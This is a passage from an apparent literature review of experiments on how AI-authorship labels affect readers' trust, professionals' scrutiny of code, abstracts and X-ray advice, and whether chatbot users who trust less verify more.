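It is unclear how well the unlabelled group represents ordinary reading. All participants had read a short introduction to logical fallacies, so those who saw no label were already looking for errors, and the AI label may have added little. Participants may also have been suspicious of unlabelled comments. When asked afterwards how much they trusted the commenter, they gave an average rating of 2.83 out of 5 with no label, 2.93 with an AI label and 3.69 with a human label. These ratings may partly reflect the task, since people who have just noticed several bad arguments will think less of whoever wrote them. But if many American readers now suspect that any anonymous comment was written by AI, an AI label would change little.

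### Three AI models and the same labels

Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments, labels and questions to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, three models released in 2025. The label did not significantly change how any of the models rated a comment's logic.

The models were steadier than people, but they were not generally better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Gemini rated sound comments 1.17 to 1.34 points higher than fallacious ones, depending on the label. The difference was 0.65 to 0.80 for GPT-5.2 and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude. On this measure, people who saw an AI label or no label did about as well as Gemini and better than the other two models, while people who saw a human label did worse than all three. Claude gave low marks to both sound comments (2.85) and fallacious ones (2.19), much as a strict reader would. The comparison is rough because the size of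 the difference also depends on how much of the scale each judge uses.

People and models were also vulnerable to different fallacies. People were relatively lenient in judging hasty generalisations, which draw a broad conclusion from a few cases, and false dilemmas, which present two options as the only ones. The models judged arguments that something is good because it is natural or traditional more leniently. A person and a model checking the same text might therefore catch more than either alone, though the experiment did not test them together. The model would be most useful to someone who is reading less carefully because the text has a human byline.

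### A label that made false posts more believable

An experiment with 433 Chinese participants in spring 2024 had a more worrying result. GPT-4 wrote eight posts about food safety and disease prevention in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. Four were accurate, and four repeated rumours that an official fact-checking site had debunked. The survey software added a red notice to posts at random, stating that they had been "detected as being generated by AI". Participants rated each post's reliability from 1 to 5.

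The researchers fitted a statistical model with true posts that had a label as the baseline. The other values in the table are differences from that baseline.

| Posts | Without label | With label | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | +0.209 | 0 | −0.209 |
| False | −0.626 | +0.087 | +0.713 |

The value for false posts without a label is the sum of three coefficients: 0.209 for having no label, 0.087 for being false, and −0.922 for the combination. Without labels, participants rated true posts 0.835 points higher than false ones. With labels, they rated false posts slightly higher than true ones, but the difference was not significant. Measured by average ratings, the label removed participants' ability to tell true posts from false ones.

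The researchers suggest that people see machines as objective, so an AI label can make a false claim that sounds factual seem more credible. They also suggest that readers see AI as cold and therefore worse at explaining accurate science. They add that attitudes to AI are relatively favourable in China.

The choice of posts offers another explanation. After a pilot with 50 people, the researchers kept only false posts with an average rating between 1.5 and 2.5 and true posts with an average above 3.5. The false posts were already fairly implausible, so the label could raise belief in them much more than it could lower it. If the red notice only made people unsure what to think, they would have moved their ratings towards the middle of the scale, raising the low ones and lowering the high ones. That would still reduce discernment, but it would not require anyone to think of AI as an authority.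 The experiment also provides little evidence about convincing falsehoods, which most need a label.

The evidence for the rise is also weaker than the sample size suggests. Among participants with average attitudes to AI, the label raised belief in false posts about food by about 1.05 points, which implies a much smaller rise for false posts about disease. Each topic had only two false posts, so much of the overall effect may come from the two about food. Participants answered one question about each post, and someone who called a post "reliable" may have meant that it sounded scientific. The posts and attitudes also date from 2024, when people had less experience of AI's mistakes.

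Participants who disliked AI judged some labelled posts better and others worse. On food, the label raised belief in false posts by 0.69 points among people with strongly negative attitudes to AI and by 1.42 points among those with the mildest. It lowered belief in true posts by 0.44 and 0.19 points respectively. Dislike of AI therefore reduced the label's effect on belief in false posts by more than it increased the effect on belief in true ones. For posts about disease, dislike of AI made no significant difference to belief in false posts and only made people doubt true ones more.

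### Labels and persuasion

A label may also have no effect on what people believe. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) asked 1,601 Americans how strongly they supported a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes, before and after they read an AI-written argument for it. The researchers told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written the argument, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

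The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose 1.04 points less among people who saw the AI label than among those who saw the human label, and 0.11 points more than among those who saw no label. Neither difference was significant. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it.

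Most participants noticed and believed the labels. In the AI-label group, 94.6% believed that an AI had written the message, and 89.3% of the human-label group believed that a human expert had. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the AI label and no label runs from −1.73 to 1.96, so a label that removed even a quarter of the messages' persuasive effect would be hard to reconcile with these data. A smaller effect is possible, and older participants did respond less to messages labelled as AI-written than to those labelled as human-written.

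These results do not show that people read carelessly. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in the messages and chosen topics on which few people had firm opinions. A reader who checked every sentence might well have found nothing wrong and changed her mind as much as one who skimmed. Testing whether the label prompted scrutiny would have required a second set of messages with weak arguments or false figures, like the weak version of the tuition article.

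### Why the experiments disagree

The table shows how an AI label changed people's ratings or opinions. The values cannot be compared directly across rows because the experiments used different scales.

| Material | Compared with | Effect on sound material | Effect on flawed material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | No label | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| Article on basic income | No label | −0.16 for accuracy | Not tested |
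| News comments | No label | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| News comments | Human label | No significant difference | −0.82 for logic |
| Weibo-style posts | No label | −0.21 for credibility | +0.71 for credibility |
| Policy messages | No label or human label | No significant difference in opinion | Not tested |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the AI label is compared with. The table shows a clear improvement only when an AI label is compared with a human label. Gallegos and colleagues argue that policymakers should compare it with no label, because most proposed laws would leave human writing unlabelled. None of these experiments shows that readers are better at telling sound material from flawed material with an AI label than with no label.

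The comparison with a human label will matter more if platforms start to certify human work. Mitrevska and colleagues see a case for labelling human-made images alongside AI-generated ones, so that viewers have information about both. For written arguments, however, Nahar and colleagues' results suggest that a label certifying human authorship might make people less critical of bad reasoning.

The experiments also differ in whether a careful reader could have found the flaw from the text alone. The snake comment contains everything needed to see what is wrong with it. Readers who suspect a headline about a politician or a post about which foods cause cancer can look for clues in the style, but they usually have to consult another source to find out whether it is true. The experiments measured ratings and opinions, and did not measure whether people looked anything up. A label that prompts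 scrutiny could therefore help readers spot fallacies but only make them more doubtful of headlines, even if they respond to the label in the same way in both cases.

The effect of the label also depends on what readers are asked. Asking how accurate an article is prompts them to consider who wrote it, whereas asking whether colleges should pay athletes makes them think about the issue, and they may use a good argument without caring where it came from. Wang and colleagues found that the same readers trusted the labelled article slightly less but supported the policy no less. The size of the studies may also explain part of the difference in accuracy ratings. Gallegos and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a 3-point difference in support for a policy, so they could easily have missed a drop in perceived accuracy as small as the one Altay and Gilardi found.

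Readers also interpret AI labels differently. Altay and Gilardi's participants generally did not trust AI to write accurate news, and took the label to mean that nobody had supervised it. An "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" sounds more competent, which may be why that label did not make the policy messages less persuasive. The Chinese participants may have associated AI with technical objectivity. In dual-process terms, all of them could have used the label as a shortcut and still reached different conclusions, because they held different beliefs about what AI does well. A label's effect depends on these beliefs, so it will probably change as people learn where AI is reliable.

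### Effects on unlabelled work

Labels can also change how people judge unlabelled content. In earlier research on fact-checking, warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe false headlines without a warning, which is called the implied truth effect. The AI version is the implied authenticity effect, in which people infer that something is genuine because it has no AI label.

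In April 2025, Pawelczyk and colleagues showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half with genuine photographs and half with pictures that AI had generated or altered. For two groups, three of the six AI pictures carried the label "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants judged whether the events in the pictures had really happened.

Each label lowered belief in the pictures that carried it by about 0.27 standard deviations, with no significant difference between the two wordings. Belief in unlabelled pictures rose by 0.057 standard deviations. Each participant saw three labelled pictures and nine unlabelled ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, belief fell by about 0.09 for each labelled picture and rose by about 0.02 for each unlabelled one, so the total rise was more than half the size of the total fall.

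The rise in confidence makes people's judgements more accurate when it applies to genuine photographs, and less accurate when it applies to AI pictures that the labels have missed. The rise was statistically significant for genuine photographs and not for unlabelled AI pictures, but the difference between the two was not significant. Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment was too small to settle the matter. They tested only images, and readers may interpret a missing label on text differently.

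Partial labelling can also remind people that they are looking at a mixture. Jakesch and colleagues (2019), whose study Mitrevska and colleagues summarise, showed people Airbnb host profiles that humans had written. Telling participants that AI had written some of the profiles lowered trust in those profiles only when participants believed that the collection contained both human-written and AI-written profiles. The researchers called this the Replicant Effect. In their account, people distrust AI authorship most when they think they have to pick out the AI-written texts.

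Labels lowered belief in true posts and headlines but not in sound news comments. The Replicant Effect may help explain this difference, because the posts and headlines appeared in mixed collections, while the comments all supposedly had the same kind of author. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues' participants read a single article and still thought it less accurate when it carried a label.

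The implied authenticity effect may depend on whether readers think the labels are complete. An unlabelled text in a mixed collection may look more trustworthy if they do, and less so if they think many AI texts are unlabelled. Readers have good reason to doubt that the labels are complete, because social media platforms cannot reliably detect AI-written text.

### Suspicion of human authors

When a text has no label, readers guess who wrote it, and their guesses are often poor. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, cites six experiments with 4,600 participants in which people identified AI-written self-descriptions with 50% to 52% accuracy, about chance level. People who use language models every day for their own writing can do much better, at least with non-fiction.

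Dibia collected 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books in early 2026 and used an AI model to find those alleging AI authorship. The model flagged 38 reviews (4.4%), but two of them contained no such allegation. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI, and the next highest was 5.7%, for gardening books.

At least two of the accusations were false. One reviewer claimed that AI had generated most of a book from 2018, and another said that a book from 2019 read like a copy from ChatGPT. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022. Dibia could not establish who had written the books, so the number of other false accusations is unknown.

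In a few cases, reviewers had good evidence, such as AI-generated pictures or an author who did not seem to exist. More often, they cited a recognisable prose style or shallow content, and seven of the 36 genuine accusations gave no evidence. Six accusations concerned study guides for computer security exams, which tend to be formulaic because they have to follow the published exam objectives.

In the labelling experiments, people learn who wrote a text and then judge its quality. Many of these reviewers seem to have first decided that a book was bad and then concluded that a machine must have written it. Such an accusation may reflect close reading, but the suspicion did not prompt that reading. Other customers then see the accusation before they buy the book, and it could affect them much as a source label would. If they respond as Altay and Gilardi's participants did, a human author with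 a formulaic style may lose some credibility even for true claims.

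## Do professionals inspect work more closely when it is labelled as AI's?

Most people in labelling experiments are general readers who lose nothing by missing a mistake. Programmers who review code and physicians who read X-rays are trained to find errors as part of their job. An AI label might therefore prompt them to check the work more closely, where other readers would only think less of it.

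Researchers have studied this most closely in code review. Before a programmer's changes go into a shared program, a colleague reads them and then approves them, comments or asks for revisions. Programmers call a proposed set of changes a pull request.

### Longer looks at labelled code

Khojah and colleagues recruited 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years' experience, for an eye-tracking experiment. Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each. People had written all the code, which came from two open-source projects, in versions that predate ChatGPT and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The researchers then added faults, such as a call to the wrong function. They asked participants to imagine working for a company that let staff generate code with an internal chatbot if they labelled it.

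Seven segments of the code carried an AI label for some participants and no label for others. Everyone saw the same code, so differences in how long people looked at a segment should come from the label, not the code's quality.

The researchers measured total fixation time on each segment, counting only moments when the eye rested on one spot for more than 200 milliseconds. They used the length of saccades, the eye's jumps between fixations, as a proxy for thoroughness, since shorter jumps suggest closer reading.

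The label made reviewers look at the code longer. Its estimated effect on fixation time was 0.33 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% credible interval from 0.09 to 0.56. The increase depended on the code. Reviewers spent about 5 seconds longer on a six-line segment with nested conditions, a third more than the average of 15 seconds. They spent an extra 15 seconds, or 60%, on a 25-line segment. The label made almost no difference for simple segments. The 60% figure is the largest of seven imprecise estimates, so the true effect on that segment is probably smaller.

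Saccade length, the distance the eye jumps between fixations, hardly changed when code was labelled as AI's. The estimated effect was 0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10, and the average jump was between 85 and 110 pixels with or without the label. Khojah and colleagues concluded that reviewers had spent more time on labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly.

Saccade length doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it shows how finely someone reads but not how often she rereads. A reviewer who went through a function line by line twice would double her fixation time without changing the length of her saccades, and most people would call that more thorough. Researchers also disagree about what short saccades mean. In an earlier study, *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (2020), Bertram, Hong and colleagues expected short saccades from people who distrust the code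 and search it inefficiently.

Extra fixation time is just as hard to interpret. Khojah and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Chandrika and colleagues in which programmers who fixated longer on buggy code found more bugs. But someone who has found a bug will probably keep looking at it, so finding bugs may cause longer fixation. Trivial oddities also attract attention. In *Effects of Coding Norm Violations on Visual Effort*, programmers fixated longer on code after researchers had altered its stated source, readability or organisation. Misused upper and lower case was among the features of the altered code that drew the most attention.

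The label may also have held reviewers' attention. It named a fictional AI tool and gave the time of generation and the supposed prompt, and the editor highlighted the whole segment. Unlabelled segments had no highlighting and no prompt. For example, one function converted Celsius to kelvin, although its description said Fahrenheit. In the labelled version, the prompt asked for kelvin, which gave reviewers an extra clue that something was wrong. To isolate the effect of AI authorship, an experimenter would have to highlight both versions and give the unlabelled one a description of its purpose.

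### What the reviewers thought they were doing

In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 participants said they had applied the same criteria to labelled and unlabelled code, but they tended to give the labelled segments a brief extra look, which they described as an instinctive check for obvious mistakes. Reviewers' accounts were therefore a poor guide to their behaviour, including the accounts of those who claimed to have been more thorough with AI code.

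The other 12 participants said they looked for different things in the labelled code. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and concentrated on readability and consistency with the rest of the file, while those who trusted it less concentrated on logical errors. A test manager who trusted AI code more than human code still spent longer on the labelled files, but he looked mainly for problems of quality, so the extra time would have helped little if the fault was a wrong formula. Measuring only total time therefore misses a potentially important effect of distrust, which is to change the errors a reviewer looks for.

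Distrust also changed how some reviewers interpreted strange code. A game developer said that when a person writes something oddly complicated, there is probably a reason, but the same code from an AI just looks strange. Reading code this way makes unnecessary complexity easier to notice. It could also produce false alarms, since a person had written the code in this experiment and may well have had a reason.

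Fourteen participants used the prompt in their reviews. Five treated it as a requirement and checked whether the code matched it, seven read it as documentation, and two did both. Comparing the code with the prompt is a modest check, and it cannot show that the programmer asked for the wrong thing.

Khojah and colleagues point out that many companies tell staff to take extra care with AI code without explaining what that involves. Their participants seem to have improvised. A person who intends to be careful but has no specific check to do may just look for longer.

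### From the code to its tests

Programmers usually write tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as expected. Khojah and colleagues left tests out so that participants would have to read the code. Bertram and colleagues included tests and found that the label affected where reviewers looked.

In the study, ten computer science students judged six bug fixes for an open-source charting program. Each fix carried the name of either a human programmer or an automated repair tool, regardless of its actual source. Students spent more time on the surrounding code when they thought a person had written the fix, and more on the tests when they thought a machine had. Total time was almost identical, at 350 and 348 seconds.

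Turning to the tests is reasonable, since repair tools of that period were known to often produce fixes that passed the available tests without solving the underlying problem. A reviewer might catch such a fix by asking whether the tests are adequate, but would miss it if merely reassured that it passes them.

The students judged 65% of the machine-labelled fixes correctly and 60% of the human-labelled ones. With 30 reviews under each label, the difference amounts to one or two fixes, and the experiment could have missed even a large effect. The shift in gaze is also uncertain, because the paper's main statistic, F(1, 5) = 2.149, corresponds to a p-value of about .20, not the reported value below .05, unless the degrees of freedom are a misprint. The students' trust in machines was mixed. They rated human-labelled fixes as more readable, but rated machine-labelled ones higher for overall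 quality and said they would rather give a critical task to the tool.

In a larger experiment from the same year, students accepted code less often when it was labelled as machine-written, but spent no more time on it. Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, asked 37 students to accept or reject 60 pull requests while lying in a brain scanner. Each request appeared with a picture of its supposed author, which was a man, a woman or a computer, and the researchers rotated the pictures so that the same code had different supposed authors.

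Students accepted 78.0% of the requests attributed to machines, 79.7% of those attributed to men and 84.4% of those attributed to women. Most of the difference comes from the higher acceptance of women's requests, although Huang and colleagues describe it as a bias against machines. With about 570 decisions for each kind of author, chance could easily produce the gap of 1.7 percentage points between machines and men. Students spent an average of 21.7 seconds on each request, whether it was attributed to a machine or a man. The limit was 25 seconds, so extra scrutiny could have added little time.

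Huang and colleagues asked students about code that was labelled as machine-generated but had all been written by people. The students made 23 comments that it was worse than human code and 8 that it was better. They were reporting differences in quality that did not exist, though only four of them said they would consider whether a person or a machine had written a pull request. The researchers did not score whether the students' decisions were right, so the experiment cannot show whether suspicion of machines helped anyone reject bad code.

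Doubts about a human author can have a similar effect on attention. In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students reviewed bug fixes supposedly written by a senior developer paid $100 an hour or a junior one paid $40. The students distributed their attention differently depending on the supposed author, but performed no better with one than the other and did not report that the author's experience had influenced them. The posted draft contains passages from a different study, so its details may be unreliable.

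### Editing abstracts

Editors who distrust a text can change it or reject it. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026) paid 297 people with a background in computer science, about 80% of them students, to edit research paper abstracts. Some received the published abstract and others one written by GPT-4o, a model released in 2024. Half of each group knew the source. All could consult extracts from the paper and earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted their version.

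The researchers measured edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Three reviewers who did not know the source then compared each edited abstract with the published one.

| Abstract | Source | Average edit distance | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Hidden | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human-written | Disclosed | 248 | 73.6% |
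| AI-written | Hidden | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI-written | Disclosed | 211 | 77.3% |

People who knew that an AI had written the abstract made slightly fewer changes to it than people who did not know, but the difference was not significant (p = .176). The paper nevertheless concludes that disclosure led to more extensive editing of AI text. Disclosure had a clearer effect on human writing, which people changed less when they knew that a person had written it (p = .045). Hazra and colleagues suggest that editors were deferring to a human author.

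When editors didn't know the source, they needed less persuasion to leave AI abstracts alone than human ones, mainly because they found the AI abstracts easier to read. But editors with doctorates edited the AI abstracts more heavily. Among editors who knew the text was AI's, those willing to use AI themselves made fewer changes. In six follow-up interviews, some editors mentioned double-checking anything from an AI because it might invent facts, but disclosing the source had no reliable effect on the style of edits.

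Disclosure may have improved the AI abstracts a little. Reviewers accepted 77.3% of them when the editor knew the source and 70.6% when the editor did not, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .081). Hazra and colleagues link the improvement to editing effort, because abstracts with more changes were accepted more often. But the informed editors made fewer changes on average, so the amount of editing cannot explain the difference. These editors may have chosen better changes, or the difference may be due to chance.

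Acceptance is also a poor measure here of how well editors caught errors. An abstract passed only if at least two of the three reviewers rated it above the midpoint of the scale, which meant "as good as the original". This rewards polish, and an abstract would not pass if its editor compared every figure with the extracts, found them correct and changed nothing. The researchers did not plant factual errors, so they could not count how many an informed editor found.

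### Physicians and wrong advice

The best evidence on errors comes from medicine. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all of the suggestions, but half of the participants thought they came from an AI and half from an experienced radiologist. Each participant saw six correct suggestions and two wrong ones.

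Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when it was labelled as AI's (p = .001). The other physicians did not rate it significantly lower. The label had a similar effect on radiologists' ratings of right and wrong advice, as one would expect from blanket scepticism. But it did not significantly affect either group's diagnostic accuracy, whether the advice was right or wrong.

Wrong advice lowered accuracy under both labels, by about 40 percentage points among radiologists and 38 among the other physicians. About 28% of radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and 28% were right both times. Among the other physicians, about 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. These shares imply that radiologists diagnosed correctly despite wrong advice about half the time, and the other physicians about 38% of the time.

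Physicians were less confident when the advice was wrong, so some may have sensed a problem without acting on it. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the advice directed people's attention to whatever fitted it. Physicians saw the advice before forming their own view, whereas they usually look at a case themselves before consulting a colleague. If the advice determines where a radiologist looks, a lower opinion of its source may not make her look elsewhere.

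The follow-up experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), found no sign of the earlier aversion. According to the abstract, physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice, but the results show no significant difference in either group. Radiologists were slightly more confident in their diagnoses when they thought an AI had advised them.

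The AI label was also associated with more correct diagnoses among the 222 physicians. On X-rays without markings to show where the problem was, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.1 times as high with the AI label as with the human one (p = .007). Within each group of physicians, across X-rays with and without markings, the difference was 3 to 4 percentage points and not statistically significant.

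All of the advice in the 2023 experiment was correct, so a physician who accepted every suggestion without looking at an X-ray would have scored 100%. The higher accuracy may therefore reflect greater willingness to agree rather than more careful checking. Because there was no wrong advice to reject, the experiment could not measure whether the label changed how often physicians caught errors.

More recent research on physicians does not necessarily address the question more directly. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) gave 420 American physicians written scenarios involving an AI tool and measured their confidence in it and how effective they thought it was. These ratings are weak evidence of what a physician would do with a wrong recommendation, because the radiologists in the 2021 study had a lower opinion of AI advice but still followed it.

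### Counting the errors

Nobody has yet shown that the extra attention professionals give to AI-labelled work helps them find more errors. Khojah and colleagues measured attention and the 2021 X-ray experiment measured errors, but neither measured both. Researchers still need to compare how many flawed and how many sound parts of the same work professionals reject when they think an AI produced it, when they think a person did, and when they have no information about the source.

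In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), ten specialised translators corrected documents that mixed human and machine translations, without knowing which was which. They changed the human translations almost as much as the machine ones, and for German to Italian the difference was not significant. The researchers proposed testing whether translators treat the same text differently depending on whether they think a human or a machine produced it.

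Another study shows why the scoring has to cover passages that were already correct. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared translators with language technology specialists as they corrected machine translations. The specialists changed more, fixing 255 of 353 errors (72%) compared with the translators' 194 of 358 (54%), but they also introduced errors into 33 correct passages, compared with the translators' 26. The difference in new errors was not statistically significant, and the groups differed in training, not in what they believed about the source. Still, edit distance alone would have shown only that the specialists changed more, not how many of their changes fixed errors and how many introduced them.

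The closest match to the full design, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), used language models as reviewers instead of people. It planted contradictions in scientific manuscripts, such as a number in the abstract that disagreed with the results, and varied whether the authors seemed to come from prestigious institutions. A similar study could give professional reviewers manuscripts with the same errors and vary whether the supposed author is a person or an AI.

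The code review experiment would need only a few changes to test whether longer inspection helps. Khojah and colleagues had already planted faults, and participants commented on each pull request before deciding whether to approve it. Researchers repeating the experiment could match those comments against a list of the faults and count complaints about sound code. If reviewers who looked 60% longer at a labelled segment found more of its faults without complaining more about sound code, the extra time would have been worthwhile.

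## Do people who trust a chatbot less verify it more?

Most chatbot users decide for themselves whether to check an answer, and they would seem likely to check more when they trust the chatbot less. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, traces this expectation to research on automation. In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in an uncertain situation. They were writing about people who rely on machines, such as operators monitoring automated equipment. Later researchers treated trust and verification as opposite ends of one scale.

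Pyae gives two reasons why this might not apply to chatbots. In the older studies, people accepted or overrode a single recommendation, and often had no way to check it in time. A chatbot user can rephrase the question, ask for the reasoning or look the answer up in another tab. Checking may take so little effort that people do it even when they expect the answer to be right.

### Confidence in AI at a particular task

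The best-known evidence for the traditional view comes from a survey of 319 office workers and other professionals who used generative AI at work at least once a week (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*). Participants described 936 tasks they had done with it and reported thinking critically in 59% of them.

For each task, participants also rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that AI could do it. Each extra point roughly halved the odds that they reported critical thinking (a coefficient of −0.69 in log odds). For example, a 60% chance at one level of confidence would fall to about 43% one point higher. Participants who were more confident in their own ability to do the task, or to evaluate the AI's output, reported more critical thinking.

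General trust in generative AI made no detectable difference (−0.01) once the statistical model included ratings of confidence in the particular task. Lee and colleagues suggest that these ratings already captured whatever general trust would have explained. A worker who trusts AI in general may still doubt that it can do tax calculations, and that specific doubt seems to go with more careful work.

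Critical thinking includes more than verification, however. In their descriptions, 114 participants mentioned comparing the output with outside sources and 23 mentioned checking sources the AI had cited, but 30 counted writing a better prompt. The task may also explain part of the result. One participant had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional and saw nothing to think critically about. For such a task, a person can reasonably be confident in the AI and check little, and neither has to cause the other.

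In a survey of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, 91.5% of those who had trouble with unreliable or locally irrelevant output said they verified AI output, compared with 80.8% of the others (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025, *Alignment Debt*). But people who check more also find more errors, so frequent checking may be why they reported unreliable output.

### A survey that found no link

Pyae asked 153 chatbot users how far they agreed with two statements, "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". The correlation between their answers was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. A perfect inverse relationship would give a correlation of −1.

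Taken at face value, the interval rules out all but a weak negative relationship. At a correlation of −0.15, trust would account for only about 2% of the variation in reported checking.

The result is less firm than it looks because it depends on five people who gave the same answer to all ten rating questions. Someone who ticks 5 throughout appears to trust the chatbot completely and always check it, which pushes the correlation upwards. Without these five people, the correlation was −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. Pyae considers the original finding unchanged because the interval still includes zero. But at −0.28, trust would account for about 8% of the variation in checking, so the survey is consistent with either no link or a weak one.

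Measuring each attitude with a single question makes a strong link harder to rule out. People answer such questions somewhat inconsistently, which makes the observed correlation weaker than the true one. If people answered each question twice and their two answers correlated at only 0.6, the observed correlation would be about 0.6 times the true one, so an observed value of −0.28 could reflect a true correlation of −0.47. Pyae acknowledges the problem and claims only to have ruled out a moderate or stronger negative relationship. The full sample roughly supports that claim, but the screened sample does not.

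Pyae's survey also included few people who distrusted chatbots. About 25 people (16%) disagreed that they generally trusted a chatbot's answers, and nearly half chose the midpoint. The survey therefore mostly compares people who trust chatbots with people who have no strong view. About 70% of the participants were students, three-quarters worked or studied in computing or engineering, and two-thirds used a chatbot every day. Some may have learned to double-check in their training, whatever they thought of chatbots.

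### How often people say they check

Surveys differ widely on how common checking is. In Pyae's survey, 67% agreed they double-checked chatbot information before acting on it. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), only 14 of roughly 1,000 respondents said they always verified a chatbot's answers, and 39 said they never did.

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites two other surveys that suggest much less checking. A global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne found that 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy, and the *EY AI Sentiment Index 2025* found that fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI-generated content.

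These figures can all be true at once, because a person who checks medical answers but not recipes can truthfully say that she double-checks, that she does not always verify and that she relies on unchecked output. The percentages depend heavily on the question's wording, and they do not show whether the people who skip checks are the ones who trust the chatbot most.

People may also be willing to skip checks that a system is designed to require. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built an AI literature-review tool that stops at set points for a person to approve its work. After a short trial, 22 of 63 participants said they would trust its summaries and reports without additional human checking. They were describing what they would do, so it is unclear how many would approve the work unread in practice.

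### What browser logs show

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) observed how people checked a chatbot's answers. They asked 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with an answer from the chatbot, which was right three times and wrong three times. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension logged the web pages they opened.

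Most people checked either every answer or none. Eighty-two participants opened at least one ordinary website (one that was not an AI tool) for every one of the six questions, and 63 never opened one. Only 54 opened one for some questions but not others. They were no more likely to do so when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, so suspicious-looking answers do not seem to have prompted the checking.

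Participants who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open another source. In a very rough conversion to Pyae's scale, trust had a correlation of about −0.4 with the tendency to open ordinary websites. The more trusting participants were more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions, which gave them no independent evidence.

This is the strongest evidence that distrust and verification go together, but it has a serious weakness. Yazan and colleagues describe trust as something participants brought to the experiment, yet they measured it afterwards, so checking may have caused the distrust. Someone who had just looked up six answers and found that other sources contradicted several of them would naturally report less trust in chatbots.

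Distrustful participants consulted more sources than trusting participants, but the two groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Distrustful participants did better when the chatbot was wrong and worse when it was right. Despite their extra checking, they seem to have doubted the chatbot's answers whether or not those answers were correct.

Checking may have helped so little because Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which sources conflict. For example, bottlenose dolphins passed the mirror test in 2001, but many websites give the credit to Asian elephants, which did not pass it until 2006. The chatbot wrongly answered elephants, and a participant who searched the web could easily find a page that confirmed the mistake. Checking would probably help more with questions that any encyclopedia answers correctly.

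### Comparing reports with behaviour

After the task, Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. The table compares the participants' descriptions with the logs.

| Checking | What participants described | Ordinary websites opened |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 17% | 41% |
| Sometimes | 58% | 27% |
| Never, or not mentioned | 26% | 32% |

More people checked every answer than said they always check, which is the opposite of what one might expect if people exaggerate their checking. The clearer discrepancy is that most participants described themselves as selective, but according to the logs, most were not. Some selective people may have checked every answer, though, because they thought all six questions were hard enough to look up.

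The logs may show more checking than people do in everyday use. Participants knew about the extension, had a search button beside every question and earned a small bonus for accuracy. Most people who started the survey left after the introduction because they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may have been unusually willing to make an effort.

A much smaller study seems to show that people hardly check. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even with ChatGPT, whose references attracted the most attention, students moved the cursor over only about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. They were still satisfied with most of the answers.

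Clicks on a chatbot's own references are a poor measure of verification because they miss people who check answers in other ways. In Yazan and colleagues' logs, links supplied by the chatbot made up only 1% of the ordinary websites that participants opened. People who want to check an answer apparently prefer to search for themselves, which is sensible if they doubt the chatbot's choice of sources.

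To properly measure the gap between how much people say they check and how much they do, researchers need both self-reports and behavioral logs for the same person and the same answer. The design of *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment on how chatbots express uncertainty, allows this comparison. The researchers logged link clicks and web searches, and also asked participants which sources they had used.

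### Assistants that are always wrong

If distrust leads people to check a chatbot's answers, they first have to learn which chatbots deserve it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how well people learn this. Participants answered 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

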